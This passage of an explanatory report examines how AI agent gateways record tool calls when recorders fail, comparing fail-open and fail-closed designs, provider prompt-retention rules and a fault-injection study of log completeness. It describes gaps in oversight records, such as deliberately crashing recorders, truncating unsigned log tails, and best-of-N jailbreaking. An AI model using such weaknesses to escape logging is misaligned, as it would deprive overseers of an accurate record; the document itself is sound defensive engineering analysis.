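The flush has to come before the call because a power cut could otherwise erase the only trace. A strict gate stores a query before answering it for the same reason. The flush need not slow the agent much, since a comparable write took a median of 0.09 milliseconds on Shaw's laptop.

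A system can also reserve disk space for gap markers, which are far smaller than recordings, so that it can still write them when the rest of the disk is full. HashiCorp's Boundary, which records administrators' remote sessions, similarly reserves a little disk space at the start of each session. *Building resiliency into Boundary session recording* explains that this reserve lets the software sign and close the recording properly even if the disk fills up.

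If the system cannot write even the marker to disk, it must again either stop or act with no trace. An organisation that wants a marker for every unrecorded action must make the system stop. Its fail-open design therefore still requires a record before the system acts, though a much smaller one.

### What a reviewer can learn from one

A reviewer could learn from the marker above that account c-118 was about to search the maintenance database at 09:14:20 without the normal record, but not what the contractor asked or whether the answer included pump 7. The marker also doesn't prove that the search ran, because the assistant could have crashed between writing the marker and searching. A second marker written after the search would confirm that it ran, if the system didn't crash before writing it.

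In Oathpost's case, the marker also means that the call was not checked against the policy, because the same service does the checking and the recording. When that service is down, a fail-open role loses both. PayPal's gateway avoids this by separating access checks from metrics, so the checks keep running if metrics fail.

Markers can also mislead anyone who counts them. If the decision point is slow rather than dead, the client may give up and write a marker while the decision point goes on to record a decision for the same call. This happened 65 times in Shaw's tests. If *r* calls have a normal record, *g* have a marker and *b* have both, the number of calls that left any trace is

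$$N = r + g - b$$

Suppose the utility's log for a week shows 4,000 recorded queries and 60 markers, and 12 queries have both a record and a marker. The total is then 4,048 queries, of which 48 lack a normal record. Finding the overlap requires a request number that appears in both the record and the marker. Shaw suggests linking each marker to the decision that the client gave up on, but has not tested the change.

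The absence of markers is weaker evidence of a complete record than it seems. A recorder can fail without detecting the failure, and a tool that bypasses it writes no markers. Someone could also delete the journal before it reaches the collector, while it is still on the machine whose behaviour is in question. Shaw did not test what happens to the journal if the client itself crashes.

Some systems keep only a count of the records they lost. NovaFabric's health file can show that a run dropped 14 records, but the count doesn't identify them. Other systems can mark a gap inside a normal record. When Oathpost loses the store that holds its call counters, it can still decide calls for roles that don't require strict enforcement. It marks the rules that depend on those counters as "not evaluated" instead of as passed, so the record stays accurate.

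### A failure rule for each kind of action

Many designs use more than one rule. Tracekit, an auditing system for AI agents, sets a failure rule for each class of tool. According to Shaw, tools in a closed class cannot run while the service that signs the records is unreachable. Tools in an open class can still run, and the service writes a signed gap record afterwards.

Oathpost sets the rule by role, the identity under which an agent acts. A role in "enforce" mode must follow the policy, while one in "observe" mode can violate it, and the log records the violation. When no decision arrives, a separate setting either refuses the call ("closed") or runs it with a marker ("open_with_alert"). Its documentation recommends "closed" for enforcing roles and "open_with_alert" for observing ones. An observing role loses little protection by failing open, since the policy would not have blocked its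 calls.

The utility could sort its assistant's actions in a similar way:

| Action | If the recorder fails | Evidence left elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Look up inspection dates | Answer and write a marker | Perhaps the database's own log |
| Look up customers' addresses | Refuse | Perhaps the database's own log |
| Close a work order | Refuse | The changed work order |
| Explain how to isolate a burst main | Answer, write a marker and alert a manager | The actions of the crew |

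The two lookups show why actions are hard to sort. If the utility sorted them only by whether they change something, both lookups would stay open. But disclosing addresses can do harm, and unlike closing a work order, it may leave no other trace. A sensible rule has to consider both the danger of an action and the value of its record, which are separate questions.

Somebody must also classify the tools in advance, and general tools are hard to classify. A tool that runs any command could list files or delete them. When NovaFabric replays an old run, it decides which tools may run for real by sorting them into classes such as "read-only" and "external side effect". It classes every call made through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools) as "unknown", and runs those calls only if the operator expressly permits it. A failure rule could likewise treat unknown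 tools as closed.

An AI assistant could also treat sessions in progress differently from new ones, as Boundary does for human administrators. When a recording server runs low on disk space, existing sessions continue but the server accepts no new sessions that need recording, according to HashiCorp's *Configure workers for session recording*. The assistant could likewise let the contractor finish but turn the next person away, provided it had kept enough space to record the rest of the session.

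Teleport's *Session Recording* describes a product in which the administrator must choose one recording mode for a whole cluster of machines. In synchronous mode, the software ends a session if it cannot record an event. In asynchronous mode, it writes the recording to a local disk and uploads it later, so a session can continue if the central service fails. An organisation that wants different rules for different machines has to set up separate, linked clusters.

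### Emergency access and default settings

An emergency exception, often called "break-glass" access, keeps the strict rule for ordinary work but lets certain people override it. At the utility, a duty engineer facing a burst main could press an override, give a reason and use the assistant for an hour without a recording. The assistant would write a marker for each query, a manager would get an alert immediately, and someone would review the episode the next day. The exception depends on that review. If the engineer can press the override every morning and nobody asks why, the utility effectively has a fail-open system.

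The override also has to work during the outage it is meant for. Oathpost's client library gets each role's failure rule from the decision point and keeps a copy. If the decision point is down, an administrator probably cannot count on changing the rule then, so the exception has to be set beforehand.

In Oathpost, a role can be stricter than its organisation's default but never looser. If the default is "closed", the organisation cannot create an open role for emergencies. To have one, it would have to leave the default open and set every other role to "closed".

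Oathpost's failure setting defaults to "open_with_alert", so if an administrator sets a role to "enforce" but overlooks that separate setting, Oathpost enforces the policy only while the decision point is responding. NovaFabric also fails open unless the operator configures it otherwise. An open default keeps a recorder failure from stopping new customers' agents, but those who need complete records have to change the default themselves.

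PayPal's engineers, by contrast, turned spending limits on by default because a limit that someone forgot to switch on does nothing, and nobody notices. The same reasoning could support making systems fail closed by default. If that setting is wrong, people will complain during the first outage, whereas a system that wrongly stays open may go unnoticed until an investigator looks for a record.

### The reply from supporters of refusal

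Supporters of refusal can point to the original design of PayPal's gateway, which sent usage events through an in-memory queue without making requests wait. Sasidharan and colleagues report that this queue silently lost data when it was full, when repeated attempts to send had failed, when a server instance was shutting down, and when a user disconnected before the response had finished. Shutdowns and disconnections are routine, so the queue was losing data even when nothing was broken.

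The engineers moved the record to the access log of Envoy, the proxy that carries all the traffic, rather than refuse requests. Envoy writes an entry for every request, including interrupted and rejected ones, and a separate program ships the entries to storage. A proxy crash or the failure of a whole machine can now lose a few seconds of entries. Opponents of refusal can fairly cite this as evidence that a better-placed record fixes most of the problem. However, an investigator may need the entries from the few seconds before a crash.

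Answering anyway is harder to defend when someone can cause the recording failure deliberately. The inequality at the start of this section treats *q* as the chance that someone will need a record lost by accident. If the failure is deliberate, the missing records are more likely to be the ones that the person who caused it wanted to hide, so *q* is higher. HashiCorp, which sells recording software, warns that a system people can bypass by crashing a service or filling a disk "becomes a target for attack". *EP Enforcement Point* (Schrock, 2026), an IETF draft about authorising agents' actions, also singles out failing open as the failure that matters, though it is concerned with unauthorised actions, not lost records.

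The argument about attackers therefore supports both designs. Someone who wants to disrupt the utility would prefer that the service stop when recording fails, while someone who wants to copy its customer list would prefer that it continue. An outage is easy to notice, but a gap marker helps only if someone reads it, and even then the content of the session is lost.

Better engineering can reduce the disagreement but not settle it. Boundary steers new sessions away from a recording server that is short of space or cut off from its storage, so a fault in one server need not keep users from starting sessions if another is healthy. After a crash, Boundary tries to finish interrupted recordings, but according to HashiCorp's *Session recording recovery*, nobody can replay a recording that still has verification errors.

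A gate could also require a durable write to a local disk, as in Teleport's asynchronous mode, instead of waiting for a central store. The utility's assistant would then keep answering through a network failure and refuse only if the local disk failed or filled up. But the recording would be less secure, because, as Teleport warns, people have more opportunity to alter or delete a local copy before it uploads.

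## The dispute over AI providers keeping customers' prompts

In the designs discussed so far, the organisation using an AI system decides whether to require recording. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, imposed a similar requirement on its customers. Organisations with no-storage agreements had to accept 30 days' storage of their prompts and the models' outputs to use Anthropic's most capable models. This is the largest public case of record-keeping as a condition of access to AI. Customers objected, a competitor offered an alternative, and within three months Anthropic announced a different design.

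### The 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It applies to "covered models", meaning Anthropic's Mythos class and any later models of similar ability that the company designates. In early December these were Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Each Fable model has the same underlying model as the Mythos version with the same number, but adds safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology.

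Most customers had nothing to change. Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans, for example. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), under which the AI provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing. It applies on every platform that offers the models, so these organisations could not avoid it by buying Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, though, the data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

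These organisations could keep ZDR for the rest of their work. Anthropic lets a customer divide its account into workspaces and turn on retention in only some of them. If the water utility had a ZDR arrangement, it could leave the pump assistant on an older model and turn on retention in one workspace for the engineers who need Fable.

### What the error message checks

Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from organisations or workspaces that have not enabled data retention. Instead of an answer from the model, the customer's software receives an error from Anthropic's application programming interface (API). Anthropic's *API and data retention* reproduces the error, which states that the organisation or workspace "must have data retention enabled".

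This differs from a recording precondition as defined earlier because the API checks a configuration setting. Once an administrator selects 30-day retention and accepts the terms, requests succeed. The setting shows that Anthropic is permitted to store the conversation and intends to, but not that a recorder is currently working or that the storage has accepted a particular prompt. Even the loosest gate described earlier, which checks the recorder once at sign-in, would detect a recorder that had been down since the previous night, whereas the retention setting would still read "on". Anthropic may run stricter checks internally, but its documentation doesn't describe any.

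Anthropic's API may reject a request because it would leave no record, yet accept another that leaves a record the customer thought it had ruled out. Some features, such as file storage and code execution, have to keep data to work, so a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement doesn't cover them. Anthropic warns ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block these features.

### Why Anthropic wanted the records

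Anthropic's main reason is that some attacks become visible only when someone compares many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose the model refuses such a prompt 99 times out of 100 and the attacker sends 300 variations. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

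$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A safety system cannot connect the 300 attempts if it discards each request after checking it. The pattern is easy to find if the requests are stored together.

Other attacks are spread across several conversations or requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Either conversation alone could be ordinary research. Similarly, a thief using a bank's stolen credentials may send requests that look normal individually and stand out only when compared with the bank's usual traffic.

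Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the preceding months, but doesn't say how many of those attempts the company could have caught only by comparing sessions. OpenAI provides better support for the argument. It told customers that the most serious risks are not always visible in a single interaction, even though it was competing with Anthropic for those customers and had a commercial reason to say that checking one request at a time was enough.

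None of this shows that 30 days is the right period. If Houze's attacker waited 40 days between the two conversations, a 30-day log would never contain both. A best-of-N attack that takes an afternoon would show up in a log kept for only a day.

### What customers objected to

By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system has flagged it. Anthropic says it records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or change. It deletes conversations after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. It can keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

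Many customers objected to Anthropic's reviewers being able to see the material at all. Anthropic reports that regulated firms often have strict rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. These firms have trained and cleared their own staff to handle it. A lawyer's duty to a client still applies when someone reads the client's file to look for hackers.

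Customers also objected to another company keeping a second store of sensitive data. A firm that adds a supplier that stores such data may have to notify all its customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. In Europe, retention by the provider is awkward to approve under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

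Confidentiality rules don't always require deletion, however. Anthropic offers organisations covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, an arrangement under which it can retain patient data with encryption, access controls and audit logging. OpenAI also lets some health customers process patient data under arrangements in which it retains the data. A hospital may have good grounds for objecting to the 30-day rule, but the fact that the data is medical isn't enough on its own.

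The other worry is that AI providers will be breached. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports an experiment in which Dragos sent nearly 2 million bait prompts to AI providers. The bait in such a test is information that nobody else should know, so anyone who uses it must have got it from the prompt. The experiment exposed three breached providers, and someone tested stolen keys to Amazon's cloud within hours. McDaniel concludes that zero data retention (ZDR) is "a promise, not a control". McDaniel has an interest in that conclusion as an employee of GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping such secrets out of prompts.

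The experiment shows that thieves take prompts from AI companies, which is a reason to store fewer of them. But zero data retention (ZDR) gives little protection against an intruder who can copy prompts as they arrive, because that intruder doesn't need a log.

Anthropic predicted this resistance in an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios. The company expected customers used to zero retention to dislike the rule, and said the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules.

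### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI instead promised, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), to keep offering ZDR to eligible API customers. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system meant to find patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic customers who disliked the 30-day rule.

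OpenAI began rolling PSP out in phases on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, describes how the implementation guide says records are made. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence for a ZDR customer:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt and the model responds.
2. A classifier (a program that sorts content by risk) refers the exchange for review, or a sampling policy selects it.
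3. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, with an expiry date 30 days later.
4. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the file, but no copy.
5. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
6. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

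A ZDR customer under PSP must set up storage for its records and must not delete them early. It can use them to investigate an alert, and it can choose to share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. The data is therefore still retained, but by the customer rather than OpenAI.

The promise also restricts human access to customers' text more than machine access. If a customer adds its own encryption key, OpenAI cannot decrypt the records with its key alone. But some program has to process the text in readable form to review it, so the customer must trust that nobody at OpenAI can access the text while that program runs. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design entirely feasible but says it is hard to verify.

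OpenAI promised a technical paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of a PSP whitepaper. Outsiders can check a paper for flaws in the design, but they cannot confirm from it that the running system matches that design.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), developed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. A customer can store the data used for monitoring in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as the use of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They flag suspected misuse to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

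Customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. Moving the logs solves a customer's storage problem, but the confidentiality problem remains if the customer leaves Anthropic's human review on. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, though the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to find people to work through the alerts.

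The Stack reports that, as a condition of access, EFS customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they now hold it themselves, choose where to keep it and apply their own retention policies. Some coverage less accurately presented the change as a retreat. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests that the requirement ended.

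Anthropic made one real exception. Until EFS was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR, even though it had called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic may have judged that these customers posed little risk, but stolen credentials are a danger even at a well-run bank. The exception suggests that Anthropic thought the added risk tolerable for a limited period.

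### The terms in December 2026

All three arrangements were in use or on offer in early December, with many conditions attached.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule still applies to every covered model, including the newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The older form of zero data retention (ZDR), now called "Legacy ZDR", isn't available for these models unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. Some organisations receive a notice that they may use Fable with ZDR. Others can turn on retention or apply for EFS, but according to Anthropic's request page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, applying does not guarantee access.

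EFS customers lose some features. The API rejects new batches of queued requests from them, and Anthropic's hosted agent service doesn't run their sessions. On covered models, a customer that uses its own encryption key also loses structured outputs, which make a model answer in a fixed format.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals do legitimate work that the company's safeguards might otherwise block. In July the programme required participants to turn on data retention. On Amazon Bedrock, the programme is now available only to customers with EFS.

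OpenAI's terms are more conditional than its announcement suggests. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and customers need approval for zero data retention (ZDR). Even then, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers if it notifies them in writing first. It has two substitutes for ZDR. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff don't review it unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that a classifier has flagged.

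OpenAI can therefore still do to a particular customer much of what Anthropic did to all its ZDR customers in June. Both companies now offer customer-held records with automated review, and both can insist on holding the records themselves. The main remaining difference is that customers using Anthropic's covered models have to qualify for an exception to provider retention, whereas OpenAI starts approved customers on ZDR and can withdraw it.

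Zero data retention (ZDR) has other exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which American law requires it to report. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers, and it may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years "even with ZDR". That clause doesn't exclude EFS, although according to the EFS announcement, flags go to the customer for review. A firm that needs certainty should get Anthropic to confirm in writing which statement applies.

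### The designs compared

The middle column assumes that an EFS customer has turned on all three options.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | All prompts and outputs of covered models | Activity data for monitoring, including conversation logs | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects |
| Location | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | The customer's cloud account | The customer's cloud account |
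| Period | 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | The customer's own policy, with automated review of a rolling window | 30 days |
| Who can read it | Approved Anthropic reviewers, with each access logged | Staff the customer authorises | Staff the customer authorises |
| Who sees an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| What an outside investigator could reconstruct | The full exchanges, if Anthropic cooperates in time | Whatever the customer has kept and agrees to hand over | The selected exchanges, if the customer agrees to hand them over |

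The last row matters most for a later inquiry. Suppose an intruder at the utility sends 20 prompts that each look harmless, so no classifier refers any of them, and the sampling policy selects a random 5% of traffic (an invented figure). On average, PSP would store one of the 20, and the chance that it would store none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Under the 30-day rule, an investigator who asked within 30 days of the first prompt could obtain all 20.

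OpenAI built PSP to detect misuse, so this isn't a flaw. Gogia says that PSP is not a forensic record for the business and that OpenAI has never claimed it was. According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted to keep enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the provider to keep the alert and the customer to keep the case records. With EFS, Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's position.

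A customer can also record its own sessions, whatever its provider stores. If the utility's gateway keeps every session, a later investigator loses only the provider's copy under ZDR. That copy has some value because the provider receives the final text, including the instructions and documents the gateway added to the question. Without it, the investigator depends on the customer, which has an interest in what the record shows.

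### The privacy cost of complete logs

Requiring session recording raises much the same privacy problem as the 30-day rule, because the log is meant to be complete. The log of the utility's assistant contains every question that staff and contractors asked and every answer they received. It also contains details of people who never used the assistant, such as a household whose address an engineer looked up.

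The cost grows with the retention period. If an organisation sends *m* prompts a week and keeps each for *T* weeks, its log contains *mT* prompts. An intruder who copies the log and then stays for *L* weeks, copying new prompts as they arrive, gets

$$m(T + L)$$

Take a utility with 4,000 queries a week:

| Retention period | Prompts lost if the intruder copies the log once | Prompts lost if the intruder also stays for a week |
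|---|---|---|
| None | Almost none | 4,000 |
| 30 days | About 17,000 | About 21,000 |
| Six months | 104,000 | 108,000 |

The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Zero data retention (ZDR) protects well against a thief who copies the log once, but much less well against one who keeps access to the system. The table also treats all prompts alike, although leaking one that contains a database password could do more damage than leaking the other 17,000.

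A provider that stores many customers' prompts is an attractive target, and one breach could expose them all. If customers keep their own logs, a breach at the utility exposes only the utility's log, but the utility may be worse at protecting data than a large AI company. Convective reminds firms adopting PSP that they now hold up to 30 days of encrypted AI interactions, which their access controls and retention policies have to cover.

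Customer custody protects the utility's secrets from the AI provider, but it does little to protect the people in the log, such as the contractor, from the utility. If an automated system wrongly flags the contractor's questions about pump controls as preparation for sabotage, EFS sends the alert to the utility, which is the contractor's client. A reviewer there may recognise the questions as routine, which is a reason to prefer local review, but may also have a say in whether the contractor gets more work.

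Many organisations accept records being kept for years when the records serve their own purposes. Anthropic keeps transcripts of some enterprise sessions on users' machines, including sessions in its coding tool, for six years unless the organisation sets a different period. It doesn't capture transcripts of sessions covered by zero data retention. A firm could reasonably want to keep records of its own staff's sessions for six years for compliance and still refuse to let a supplier's reviewers read 30 days of them.

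A short retention period limits investigators, who can use a recording only if the problem comes to light before the recording expires. Pump 7 broke down a week after the contractor's query, so a 30-day log would still contain the answer. If the utility reviewed its assistant's sessions once a quarter, two thirds of them would already be gone. Keeping flagged conversations longer, as Anthropic does, helps only if they are flagged in time. A wrong answer about an overdue inspection doesn't look like misuse, so a misuse classifier would probably not flag it.

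The utility could reduce the cost by, for example, keeping full recordings for 30 days and an audit trail without the content for six months. Sharif's format, which leaves out the text of prompts and answers, would suit the audit trail. Four months after the pump query, a reviewer could still establish that account c-118 had searched the maintenance database, but could not tell whether the answer had included pump 7 unless someone had saved a copy.

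## Whether records stay complete when the recorder fails

Supporters of refusal expect a system that records before it answers to keep a complete log when something fails. Shaw's study of Oathpost, the system whose policy decision point rules on AI agents' tool calls, is the most direct test of this. The decision point commits each decision to a hash chain in its database before it answers, and returns an error if it cannot. Shaw broke the system in 13 ways and looked for decisions that had reached a client but left no record.

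### Five properties of a complete record

Every request in the study has a unique ID, which the decision point copies into its record. For a request *r*, let *n*(*r*) be the count of decision records in the chain that carry its ID. Slightly simplified, Shaw's five properties are:

1. Answer recorded. If a client received a decision on *r*, then *n*(*r*) = 1, and the record shows the same decision that the client received.
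2. Single record. For every request that a client sent, *n*(*r*) ≤ 1.
3. No phantom record. For any ID that no client sent, *n*(*r*) = 0.
4. Chain intact. The sequence numbers run 1, 2, 3 and so on without a gap or a repeat, and every fingerprint matches.
5. Fail mode honoured. If a role must fail closed, its call runs only after the client has received a recorded "allow". If a role may fail open, every call that runs leaves a decision record or a gap marker.

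With *g*(*r*) = 1 when a gap marker exists and 0 when it doesn't, the rule for fail-open roles is

$$r \text{ ran} \;\Rightarrow\; n(r) + g(r) \geq 1$$

Properties 1 to 3 concern completeness, and property 4 concerns integrity. None of them concerns coverage, because Shaw assumes that every tool call goes through the decision point.

A log alone cannot show that its newest entries are missing, so Shaw had the test clients note every request they sent and every answer they received. After each run, Shaw killed the decision point so that nothing more could reach the database, and a checker program compared the clients' notes with the chain. The checker matched requests to records by ID, so it did not depend on clocks agreeing. Three separate tools then verified the chain, one of them without access to the database.

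### Thirteen faults

Each run lasted 75 seconds, with about 30 requests a second. The fault usually began at 20 seconds and ended at 40. Shaw stopped, crashed and froze the database, cut or slowed its network connection, filled its storage, and killed the decision point. Shaw also crashed and froze two supporting services: the policy engine and the store that holds call counters. Shaw did five runs for each of the 13 faults and five with no fault, for a total of 70.

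The clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals. The other 1,668 requests got no answer. The checker found each of the 125,112 decisions in the chain exactly once. It found no phantom records, and all 70 chains passed verification.

The table shows some of the conditions. Each row covers five runs and 11,139 requests.

| Fault | Refused | No answer | Recorded, but no answer arrived | Answered after more than 2 seconds |
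|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database crashed | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Database frozen | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Network cut, then restored | 2,573 | 49 | 45 | 177 |
| Network cut, then connections reset | 2,570 | 39 | 2 | 194 |
| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Evidence storage full | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision point killed three times per run | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
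| Counter store crashed | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |

The full-storage fault most resembles the utility's full disk. Shaw left 512 kilobytes free, and the decision point kept answering for a few seconds until it had used them up. It then refused every request, and no decision went out without its record. However, only the evidence table ran out of room in the test. The database's separate recovery log still had plenty of space, while a full disk at the utility could stop both.

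### A weaker setting that lost records

To test whether the checker could detect missing records, Shaw repeated the database crash with asynchronous commit, a faster PostgreSQL setting that confirms a write before the data reaches the disk. With this setting, the crash should have caused some records to go missing. Across five runs, the checker found seven decisions that clients had received but that were missing from the chain, with at least one in every run. Clients had received each of these decisions between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after Shaw issued the command to kill the database.

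All five chains still verified, because only the newest entries were missing.

With the durable setting, the same crash lost no decisions in five runs, while all five runs with the weaker setting lost some. If the setting made no difference, the chance that the five runs with losses would all be those with the weaker setting is 1 in 252. Only seven decisions were lost because the clients were sending just 30 requests a second and a crash erases only the decisions from the last moments before it.

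Sequence numbers do not solve the problem in a design like Shaw's, because a record gets its number when the database writes it. If record 500 disappears in a crash, the chain ends at 499, and the next decision after the restart becomes the new record 500. To detect the loss, a person or system unaffected by the crash must have a record that an earlier record 500 existed.

A client or an outsider could hold the evidence needed to detect missing records. Beshane's prototype gives each client a signed receipt, which the client can keep and later use to challenge the operator to produce the matching record. An outsider could hold a recent checkpoint. For example, Arslan's verifier for Janus can detect that records are missing from the end of an exported log if the export includes a signed summary or if the auditor obtained the expected last fingerprint separately. Without either, the verifier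 treats the export as a complete, shorter log.

### Why "recorded" does not mean "ran"

Shaw's faults also caused errors in the opposite direction. The chain contained decisions for 287 requests that the client never received an answer to, about 17% of unanswered requests. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those returned, arrived more than two seconds after the request. Oathpost's client library gives up after two seconds, so a real client would already have applied its failure rule.

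When Shaw cut the network connection and later restored it, waiting messages got through and the database completed the writes, in some cases after the client had given up. This left 45 records of decisions that nobody received. When Shaw reset the connections instead, the database abandoned the unfinished writes, and there were only two such records.

In one case the client received a refusal although the chain recorded an "allow". The database had made the record permanent just before it crashed, but the decision point lost the connection before it got confirmation that the record existed, so it refused.

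If this had happened to the 450-dollar refund, the log would contain an "allow" for a refund that the agent never paid. This is the safer kind of error, because no money moves without a record, but an auditor who added up the recorded refunds would get the wrong total. Each entry shows only that the decision point reached a decision, so the auditor needs the client's own log or the payment system's records to find out whether the tool call ran.

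Recording later would not remove the problem. Over an unreliable network, no procedure can make securing the record and delivering the answer to the client a single event, so a failure can always occur between the two. Shaw suggests that clients send their deadline with each request, so that the decision point can refuse the request and record nothing once the deadline has passed. That would shorten the interval, but Shaw has not tested it.

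### What the agents' software did with each answer

The checker in the main experiment had the decision point's answers but no record of whether anything ran. Shaw therefore made 17,810 calls through Oathpost's client library and logged each time a tool ran. Shaw did one set of runs without faults and crashed the database, the decision point or the counter store in others.

| Fault | Fail-closed role: calls run | Fail-closed role: calls refused | Fail-open role: calls run | Of these, with a gap marker only | Of these, with a marker and a record |
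|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Database crashed | 1,984 | 199 | 1,888 | 62 | 0 |
| Decision point killed | 1,797 | 60 | 1,770 | 41 | 0 |
| Counter store crashed | 2,018 | 105 | 1,989 | 0 | 65 |

No fail-closed call ran without a recorded "allow", and every fail-open call that ran left a record or a marker. The 65 calls that left both a record and a marker are the double entries described earlier.

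Both sides of the dispute can use this table. Under the three faults, the fail-closed role made 6,163 calls, and the client refused 364 of them. The fail-open role made 5,647 calls and ran them all, but 103 left only a marker. The fail-open role's list of what happened is as complete as the fail-closed role's, but the 103 markers contain no decision because nobody checked those calls against the policy. Markers could satisfy an organisation that only needs to know that something happened, but not one that needs to know what happened and on whose authority.

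### How far to trust the zero

Shaw observed no missing decisions, but that does not establish how rarely one would go missing. A common rule of thumb puts the probability of an event that never happens in *N* independent trials below about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. For 125,112 decisions, the bound would be 0.0024%. Shaw rejects this calculation because the decisions were not independent trials. Nearly all of them came when a crash could not have erased them. Decisions are at risk in the few hundred milliseconds around the start or end of a fault, so the estimate should be based on the number of faults.

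There were five database crashes. If each crash had a probability *p* of losing at least one record, the chance of five crashes without a loss would be (1 − *p*)⁵. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

Five crashes without a lost record are therefore compatible, at the same confidence level, with a system that loses records in almost half of its crashes. Shaw injected 75 faults, counting each killing of the decision point separately. Pooling them would lower the upper bound on the loss rate to about 4%, but pooling is valid only if a frozen policy engine is as likely to lose a record as a crashed database, which is implausible.

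The design is the better reason to expect no losses, because the system doesn't produce an answer until the database has confirmed the write, and databases have confirmed durable writes this way for decades. The experiment shows that this implementation follows the design under the faults Shaw tried, and the control shows that the checker can detect at least one kind of failure.

It has been shown to detect only that kind. Shaw did not build weakened versions that write a record twice, invent a record or break the chain, so the checks for those properties have never been tested against a violation. The real client library resends a request after a refusal, but the test clients in the main experiment never did. Shaw concludes from reading the code that a retry could create a second record of the same call if the first record had survived undetected by the decision point. The one refusal with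 a recorded "allow" was such a case, so retrying that request would probably have violated property 2.

All the components ran on one laptop that was also in ordinary use, and Shaw injected one fault at a time. Shaw built both the system and the checker. The published archive lets others recount the results but not recompute the fingerprints, because it leaves out the chains. The system's source code was not yet public when the paper appeared.

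None of the faults involved anyone trying to hide anything, either. Oathpost periodically signs a checkpoint over its recent records, and at times several hundred records were not yet covered. A malicious operator could delete those from the end of the chain, and the shorter chain would still verify, as it did in the control. A copy of the latest fingerprint held by an outside party would expose the deletion, but Shaw did not test this.

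### Crashes and power failures

Tracekit, the auditing system that sets a failure rule for each class of tool, has been through a similar test. Its own account is a preprint by Ghosh, which Shaw summarises. The test killed the system abruptly 30 times in each of its two recording modes. A checker then checked that every acknowledged call was in the log at the position Tracekit had given it, and that every unacknowledged call was either in the log or covered by a gap record. It found nothing missing. Tracekit also went through outages of its signing service, network, outside witness and storage.

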